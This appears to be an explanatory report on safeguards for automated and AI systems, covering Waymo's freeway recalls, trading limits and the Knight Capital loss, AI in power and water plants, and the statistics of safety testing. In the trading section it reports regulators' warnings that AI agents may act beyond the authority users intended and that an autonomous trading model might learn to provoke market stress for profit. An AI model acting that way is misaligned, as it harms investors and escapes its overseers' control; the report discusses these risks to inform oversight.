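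Remote assistants can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, described a case in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car asked an assistant whether a school bus had its signals on, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Many cars may also need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent a surge of requests to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. The company said the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. An operator that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people during a surge like this.

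### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking its driverless service onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones in six separate events. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. (NHTSA is the federal road safety regulator.)

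Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more if a car entered a zone.

The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which cites Waymo's records. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

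On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo, which had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, then paused them in its other markets as well (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars still drive on city streets.

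California's DMV can revoke an autonomous vehicle company's permit over an imminent hazard, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. Rules the state adopted in April also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. For example, if the known danger is on freeways, the DMV can ban the fleet from them and let the rest of the service continue.

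Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which Rivers reports cover 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. The only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one at the end of November. The second concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

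To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department has good reason to ask for evidence rather than just another update, because Waymo's June fix did not prevent the autumn incidents. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier software update stopped the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the reported violations came after it.

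Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so the ban may make some passengers less safe if they go back to ordinary cars for longer trips. That argument would be stronger if the company could show the same record on freeways with closed lanes. The ban has one clear advantage over the software fix because the car only has to identify which road it is on.

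### How can a car tell that it has left its domain?

Some boundaries are easy to monitor. A car can measure its position and speed, track the time and detect rain. A lane that closed an hour ago is much harder to recognise, because the map still shows an open road and the evidence may be a few cones in the dark.

A vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond too weakly. In April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

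As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This is often the better approach, because the operator can use a forecast to rule out a road before any car has to estimate the depth of the water. However, some dry roads will also be off limits. Lists of planned roadworks can help in the same way, but only if the road agency keeps them up to date.

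In emergencies, California's rules let local officials send companies a temporary no-go zone, and the companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. That is quick enough to clear the streets around a fire that will burn for hours, but it does little to help the first firefighters to arrive, since a car at 30 mph covers a mile in that time.

The car still needs to detect whatever nobody has reported. It can compare camera images with the map, check whether its sensors agree with each other, and treat unfamiliar scenes as suspect. Each check will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose an unexpected closure occurs once every 10,000 freeway miles, and a detector catches 99% of closures but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary miles. Over a million miles, it would catch 99 of 100 closures and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about ten for each closure it caught.

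If every alarm made the car stop in its lane, the detector could cause more harm than it prevented. If the car only slows a little and checks again, 1,000 false alarms are tolerable, so a graded response lets designers use a more sensitive detector. The car must still stop or leave the lane once the evidence is strong, a step that was missing in the flood case.

### Limits on orders, firms and markets

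A trading program works mostly with numbers, such as prices, quantities and amounts of money at risk, so software can check them exactly. Before an order reaches an exchange, a pre-trade control rejects it if it exceeds fixed limits.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't rely on a customer's software alone.

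The EU's counterpart, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is more specific. It requires limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages, as well as a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must have a kill function, usually called a kill switch, that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The American rule doesn't mention kill switches by name.

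A kill switch can't undo completed trades, and a trader can dismiss a warning, so both are poor substitutes for a limit that blocks orders. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader was able to dismiss a pop-up without scrolling through all the warnings, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million and criticised the lack of a hard block on the whole order.

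Circuit breakers apply to the whole market and are separate from each broker's controls. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3.25 pm, and again if the fall reaches 13% before that time. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% halted the market four times in March 2020. EU law has no single equivalent, but requires each trading venue to be able to halt or constrain trading when prices move sharply.

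### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The SEC described the incident in an October 2013 order, its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

1. Knight wrote new code so that it could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed.
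2. Power Peg broke large "parent" orders into small "child" orders. A counter was supposed to stop it once the parent order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.
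4. When the market opened, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It kept sending child orders however many had already gone through.

The faulty server processed 212 orders from Knight's customers, and the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

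Knight had no automatic link between its exposure and its ability to send orders. The unwanted trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Knight's total position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

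Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled", but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool relied on people to watch it and didn't alert them automatically when a limit was exceeded.

Once trading began, Knight's technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still connected to the market. The firm had no adequate procedure for such an incident. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too and increased the flood of orders. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have prevented much of the loss. But even a perfect response within one minute would have cost millions, so the automatic limit matters more.

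### Do the same limits work for AI traders?

Pre-trade controls don't depend on how a program chose its order. Knight's router was ordinary software, and the limit that would have stopped it would also stop a learned model from buying too much. Such a limit is a simple form of runtime assurance, since the backup only has to refuse the order.

FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that AI agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their many-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do and deciding where a person should oversee them. Existing limits on orders partly address these concerns.

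Trading limits cover less of the danger that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described in April 2025. If many firms rely on similar models, the models may all sell at the same time. If 50 firms each had a limit of $200 million, together they could sell $10 billion in a few minutes without any firm breaking its limit. The committee also warned that a sufficiently autonomous model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. A model could do this with orders of normal size, so a size limit wouldn't catch it. Market-wide circuit breakers would slow the resulting fall, but only after prices had moved a long way.

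### What a wrong trigger costs

Every limit will sometimes stop something harmless. How strict it should be depends on what that costs and who pays.

| Limit | Typical cost when it triggers wrongly | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | A delayed or missed trade | The firm or its customer |
| Firm's kill switch | Unfinished trades that leave the firm exposed to price changes | The firm |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Nobody can buy or sell for a time | All investors |
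| Car slows down | A short delay | Passengers and nearby drivers |
| Car stops in a freeway lane | A possible crash or a blocked ambulance | Anyone on the road |
| Ban on freeway trips | Longer journeys, fewer rides | Passengers and the company |

Pre-trade limits cost little compared with the losses they prevent. If a firm's limit wrongly blocked 100 orders a year at an average cost of $5,000 each, it would cost the firm $500,000 a year. It would be worth having even if it prevented a loss like Knight's only once in 900 years. Firms can therefore afford strict limits, as long as staff can quickly raise one for a genuine large order, with a second person's approval required.

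Halting a whole market is riskier, because investors may react to the limit itself. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading when shares fell 5% and closed the market early when they fell 7%. It ended trading early twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before the breaker closed the market, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

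Operational limits are hardest to apply to cars because a moving car can't simply do nothing, whereas an exchange can reject an order and leave everything as it was. A power plant may have the same problem, since an unnecessary shutdown can leave its customers without electricity. A fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week and stops needlessly once in 10,000 rides would make 50 needless stops a week, some of them in fast traffic. Keeping the cars off roads without a safe place to stop reduces that risk more reliably than making the detector that triggers the stops less sensitive, which would let more cars drive into closed lanes.

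## How are the safeguards combined in power, water and industrial plants?

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and valves. A needless shutdown can cut off electricity or water, and a fault that nobody stops can injure people, so plants need several safeguards that work together. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes how to combine them when part of the system is AI. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote this guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the US and five other countries.

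### How a plant differs from an office

A mistake on an office computer can often be corrected later, but a controller that adds too much of a chemical to drinking water can harm people before anyone notices the error.

Timing is also stricter. A controller may have to read a sensor and adjust a valve several times a second, and a correct answer that arrives late may be useless. An AI system on a distant server adds delay, and the connection to it can fail.

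Plants keep equipment for decades, and older controllers often lack standard data formats and the computing power to run a model. A waterworks has to keep supplying water, so its engineers may wait months for a planned shutdown to install an update that an office could install overnight.

Engineers commonly divide a plant's systems into levels. Sensors and motors are at the bottom, followed by local controllers, control-room systems and site-wide monitoring, with the company's business network at the top. According to CISA, predictive models typically work at the lower levels, for example to spot early signs that a machine is failing. Language models typically work in the business network, sometimes on data the plant has exported. This keeps the less predictable kind of AI further from the equipment.

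### Five layers between the AI and the equipment

The agencies group their advice under four broad principles, but the main technical measures form a single design with five layers.

As a strict form of least privilege, the plant pushes selected data out to the AI system, which has no standing access to the control network. For data that must reach the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that staff can audit. An attacker who takes over the AI can still give staff bad advice but has no direct path to the valves.

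The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can review them through their existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution when AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

**Safety thresholds.** Where AI changes the controls, certain events should bring in an operator, such as a reading outside the safe range or a conflicting signal from another sensor. The threshold must leave the operator enough time to respond. Suppose AI runs the pumps that fill a water tank, and a fault makes water enter 10 cubic metres a minute faster than it can drain. If an operator needs 15 minutes to notice the alarm, check the tank and close a valve, the alarm must sound while the tank still has room for at least 150 cubic metres. A turbine that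 suddenly loses its load can reach a dangerous speed within seconds, so it needs automatic protection.

Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from every person and ordinary machine. If it works through an operator's account, an investigator can't tell whether the AI or the operator opened a valve. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but it suggests that many companies would struggle to investigate an accident.

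**Reversion** means returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails or its performance drops below a set level. This is a form of runtime assurance, with the plant's ordinary controls as the backup. Staff must plan how to bypass the AI and must keep the older controls working, which reduces the savings from automation.

An AI system can adjust a plant's equipment only if the plant opens a path for commands into the control network, and an attacker may be able to use that path too. The agencies prefer designs that only send data out of the network, but they do not rule out others. A plant that lets commands in depends much more on its thresholds and its fallback.

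### Why language models should not make safety decisions

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that it can invent plausible but false information, which could lead operators to damage equipment or run a plant unsafely.

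The guidance also notes that developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so the same question can produce different answers. It adds that it is hard to work out why the model gave a particular answer, which makes errors difficult to diagnose and audits difficult to pass.

Better models weaken the argument from reliability, and a plant can turn off much of the randomness. But a safety function has to work in rare emergencies, and good average performance is weak evidence that it will. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 emergencies, testers would need about 30,000 realistic cases with no dangerous answers. A simple pressure switch is much easier to test because it responds to one measurement.

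The statement covers models that make decisions, but a model that only advises can also mislead. If it wrongly summarises a list of alarms and the operator acts on the summary, the operator has formally made the decision but based it on the model's error. The operator therefore needs the original readings as well as the summary.

### A generator, layer by layer

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants AI to detect likely generator failures 30 days in advance. It hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company first has to ask whether an established tool would do the job. If it chooses AI, the layers work roughly as follows:

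1. Sensor readings and maintenance records go to a separate data zone. The company protects the data, logs any access or changes, and keeps the transfers below 80% of the network's capacity.
2. The model reads this data and predicts when the generator will need maintenance. It has read-only access, so it cannot send the generator a command.
3. A simpler statistical check looks for outliers in the predictions. A sudden jump could mean that the generator is failing or that the model is.
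4. The recommendation appears on the operators' usual screens. Staff can compare it with temperature, vibration or voltage readings, or go and listen to the machine, before the operations team schedules any work.
5. A log records the time, inputs and outputs of every prediction.
6. If the model becomes unreliable, the company can return to its ordinary maintenance schedule.

This is a sensible use of AI because a prediction 30 days ahead leaves plenty of time for a person to check it. However, the example covers only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, especially if the company has cut its routine inspections because it trusts the model. Keeping the inspections would protect against that but would save less money.

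The example also requires false alarms to be rare but gives no maximum rate. Suppose a company has 50 generators that suffer ten failures a year in total, and the model checks each generator once a day. If it warns of nine of the ten failures but raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the checks of healthy machines, it will produce about 90 false alarms a year, or ten for every real warning. Staff who investigate each one may have less time for other work and may start to dismiss the alarms. CISA and its partners warn that such errors distract operators and can cause further mistakes, but give no measurements of the extra workload.

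### What grid operators use today

Before a company takes a power line or generator out of service for maintenance, the grid operator generally has to review the request, because some combinations of outages could overload other lines. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, began testing an AI assistant for these reviews in 2025. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explained in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the tool would look for anomalies in requests, find relevant procedures and past cases, and recommend next steps, but operators would still make the final decision.

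The assistant, Genie, is now in daily use, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an OATI executive's account of a 2026 conference panel. OATI built Genie. CAISO also coordinates grid reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 700 new outage requests a day. Reviewing them takes roughly 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes per request. Each night Genie analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, so its report is ready before the reviewers start work. It also finds operating procedures in seconds, a task that used to take minutes.

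These results show that the software is fast, but not that reviewers catch more problems or even finish sooner. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that in mid-2025 CAISO had chosen total review time as its first measure and was still working out a baseline. Khuhro gives no before-and-after comparison of review time and no rate of missed problems.

An audience member asked the panel how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the AI with established methods, checking it separately for each use, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. The comparisons are good advice, but human review may be a weaker defence than it sounds, because people who see a system's report first often overlook what it left out, as the mammogram readers did.

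Other control-room tools are at an earlier stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has a prototype called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. It keeps operational data separate from the language model and can run on a utility's own computers without an internet connection. EPRI says its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" but presents no test results. Even with accurate data, a model could misinterpret the question or explain the answer badly. A recent version also suggests basic actions, which makes such mistakes more serious.

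EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, helps engineers with planning studies. It drafts a scope of work for the engineer to approve, then sets up simulations and writes reports. Planning is a safer place to start because an engineer can find a mistake in a study before anyone changes the grid.

The US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing an alarm tool that also runs on site. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists several obstacles to such tools: confidentiality agreements keep grid data from AI developers, models may encounter extreme conditions that were not in their training data, and security rules make utilities reluctant to use the cloud. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time.

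The most promising safeguard is to have AI agents check their proposed actions with a conventional grid simulator. On Khuhro's panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another government laboratory, described agents that use such simulators. The simulator can calculate whether the grid would keep working after a proposed action if a line or generator failed. It relies on physical laws, so it is a more independent check than a second language model. But the laboratory warned that out-of-date information could lead to invalid answers and even cascading failures.

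### AI that controls cooling directly

All of these grid tools leave the final decision to people. Google let AI control the cooling in its data centres, which uses a lot of energy. An earlier system, introduced in 2016, recommended settings, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a successor that adjusted the cooling itself.

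Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions it was unsure about, checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and sent the best ones to the data centre. The local control system then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI broke a safety constraint, control passed smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch back to the conventional rules at any time.

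Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for more safety. By the company's own before-and-after figures, the improvement in cooling efficiency since AI control began still rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local checks blocked an action or how often operators took over, so the results are better evidence of the savings than of how well the safeguards worked.

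The design also differs from the later government advice, because a cloud system regularly sends commands into the plant. The local check makes this reasonable, because an attacker who took over the cloud system could not exceed the local limits without also breaking into the local controls. The attacker could still choose wasteful or damaging settings within those limits.

Cooling is well suited to direct control because temperatures usually change slowly enough for the conventional controls to take over. A chemical reactor or a fault on the grid may leave far less time, so Google's success does not show that the same design would be safe in those cases.

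### Voluntary advice and few standards

The 2025 guidance is voluntary, so a plant can adopt only the cheapest layers, and outsiders may never find out. In New York, however, the Public Service Commission ordered utilities in September 2026 to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for managing them, as Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that reports will be due twice a year.

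The commission said it was unclear how widely the state's utilities use AI, so an inventory is a sensible first step. The commission will also judge whether the companies' procedures are adequate. But a good written procedure does not prove that an operator has time to respond to an alarm or that the backup controls work.

Technical standards are of limited help to plants. CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mainly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. A columnist at RTO Insider, which covers electricity markets, warns that the industry could bring random behaviour into systems designed to be predictable unless it quickly defines "reliable AI".

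The fallback to manual control also depends on staff who can still run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode manual skills, and argue that keeping a human in the loop helps to maintain them. This argument is only partly convincing, because operators get little practice at manual control by approving recommendations. The agencies' advice to train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors is useful, but they do not say how often operators should practise without AI. CAISO's *2025 year in review* reports that the grid operator has expanded its training and emergency operations space, which could be used for such practice.

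In April 2026, NIST announced work on a critical-infrastructure profile, a version of its general AI Risk Management Framework for sectors such as energy and water. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) says the profile will address predictable behaviour, explainability, rigorous testing and fail-safe operation, including in plants with old equipment. The profile should also help operators tell their suppliers what they need.

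The concept note is a plan without detailed requirements or a publication date. On the accompanying page, *Concept Note*, NIST invited operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. Their experience could help NIST answer questions that the 2025 guidance leaves open, such as how many false alarms a control room can handle and how quickly an operator must be able to take over.

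## What can safety testing show before and after release?

Before an AI system is allowed to drive a car or run a pump, testing can give engineers good evidence of how often common faults will occur and whether the backup will work when they do. The evidence about rare faults is much weaker, and an update to the system can make the results out of date.

### Six stages of testing

Developers usually start with cheap tests and move towards real use. A company developing a driverless car might go through six stages:

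1. Offline tests run the software on recorded data with known answers, such as street scenes in which people have marked every pedestrian. They show how often it misses someone. A recording can't react, so they don't show what would have happened next.
2. In simulation, the car's actions change the scene. Testers can see whether a late detection leads to a crash, and can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone.
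3. Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the car's real computer, and perhaps its brakes, to the simulated road. They can reveal problems that a simulation on an office computer misses, such as overheating or a braking command that arrives too late.
4. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software receives live sensor data and records what it would do while a person drives. This exposes it to scenes that no test designer thought of. Its choices have no effect, so testers still can't see how other people would respond to them.
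5. A limited release puts a few cars in control on a few streets, often with a safety driver at first. The company might learn, for example, that other drivers cut in front of a car they expect to brake.
6. Monitoring after full release can find faults too rare for a small fleet to encounter, as well as changes in the roads and traffic.

Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes, but not that it avoids mistakes people wouldn't make, as when a Cruise robotaxi misread a collision and dragged a pedestrian.

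Office software can go through most of the same stages. A benefits office could run a new claims tool alongside its staff for a month, without acting on the tool's decisions, and compare them with the staff's. When the decisions differ, someone has to check which was right, because the staff make mistakes too. If both make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

### What a clean test result proves

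Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an AI system completes 300 tests without a failure, its developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 47,000 tests in total, because the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests. If they fix the fault, they have a new version and, strictly, should start counting again.

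The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers produce 30,000 simulated drives by changing the weather in 300 basic scenes. If the weather makes no difference to the software, they have effectively run only 300 tests, and the bound is 1%.

Testers can get around the limit for known dangers by simulating only the dangerous moments. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once every million miles. About 3,000 simulations without a failure would show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases, or less than once in a billion miles. Showing this on real roads would take 3 billion miles. However, the result depends on how realistic the simulator is and how accurately the testers have estimated how often the danger occurs, and it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

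### How many miles would prove a car safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

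Other claims need far more driving. The last row of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

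By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the first figure. But that figure applies only if nobody has died, and at least one person has. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. Its comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused, as the human figures do.

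Waymo has driven more than enough miles to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, versus 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

### Where the human benchmark comes from

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, and leaves out freeways. It counts each vehicle in a crash separately, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven cars. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crowded districts tend to have more crashes.

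Waymo then raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

The human-driver benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk and tired drivers. It is therefore suitable for judging whether replacing today's average driver would reduce injuries, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Human drivers also tend to have older cars than Waymo's. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addressed this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people, and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

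Independent researchers have reached similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

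The institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and the other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) adds that some firms treat safety data as a competitive asset.

### The dispute over fatal crashes

Critics mostly accept that minor crashes have fallen but question whether this means fewer deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected to Waymo's claim that it was already saving lives. Waymo gave about 50,000 rides a week at the time, and Koopman estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. It now gives more than ten times as many rides, which would shorten that to about two years. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis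 Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argues that even if the technology proves safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes.

At the 2013 national death rate per mile, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven. With so few deaths expected, recording only one would not prove that the cars are safer. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

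Waymo counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death for its vehicles, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. So deaths will probably turn out to be lower as well, unless the few remaining serious crashes are unusually deadly.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. A report by Impact NYC found that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects this finding. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison for a taxi service. But Waymo's rate is based on only about three serious crashes, all in other cities, so one more or fewer would change it considerably.

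A large improvement would take much less driving to prove than the 20% improvement in the table. If the company's fleet had no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles, the company could say with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the 2013 human rate. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about an 87% chance of achieving this.

Waymo's evidence is strong for injuries on city streets but still inconclusive for deaths. It does not cover freeways, where California has since barred the cars.

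### Why agents are harder to test

A car has one main task, and people broadly agree on what counts as a crash. An AI agent may have to book a trip one day and reconcile accounts the next, with many acceptable ways to do each. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences in advance. An agent that chooses among eight tools at each of 20 steps has more than a billion billion possible sequences.

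Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the agent finishes correctly only 82% of the time. Testing the steps separately would make the agent look much more reliable than it is.

Long runs are expensive as well. At $2 a run, 30,000 runs would cost $60,000, and checking them by hand at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that most deployers can't afford reliable coverage. Software can do some of the checking, but it may accept a correct result that the agent reached using a forbidden method.

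Silent running is also less useful for agents. A claims tool can produce a complete decision without anyone acting on it, but an agent that has to send an email and wait for the answer can't continue until the email is sent. Testers therefore need realistic simulations of the people and services the agent deals with. They also have to keep the simulations up to date, because a redesigned website or a changed tool can break an agent that worked the week before.

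### Testing the agent and its reviewer together

The READY method, which Chatrath and colleagues used to compare agents on audits of patient records, tests the whole arrangement of agent and reviewer:

1. The agent completes a set of representative cases and gives its confidence in each answer.
2. Using half of the cases, the testers choose a confidence threshold. The organisation would accept answers at or above it and send the others to a reviewer.
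3. They fix the threshold and test it on the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of correct results reaches the target.

If c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

With Sonnet 5, clinicians would review 29.6% of cases. About 84% of the answers accepted without review were right, so if clinicians got 90% of the cases they reviewed right, overall reliability would be about 86%.

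READY lets an organisation measure h or assume a value for it. In this study, h was assumed to be 90%, and 15 of the 16 agents qualified at the 76% target. One of the 15, Gemini-3.1-Pro, qualified only by sending every case to a clinician, because its stated confidence took just five values and no threshold was useful. The remaining agent, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2% but failed because the lower bound was 72.5%.

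The lowest reviewer accuracy (h) at which each agent would still qualify was 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Physicians who used CORA, the medical question-answering tool, ended up right in 82.6% of cases. If clinicians did no better on these audits, GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the assumed 90% is optimistic, especially since reviewers would receive the harder cases.

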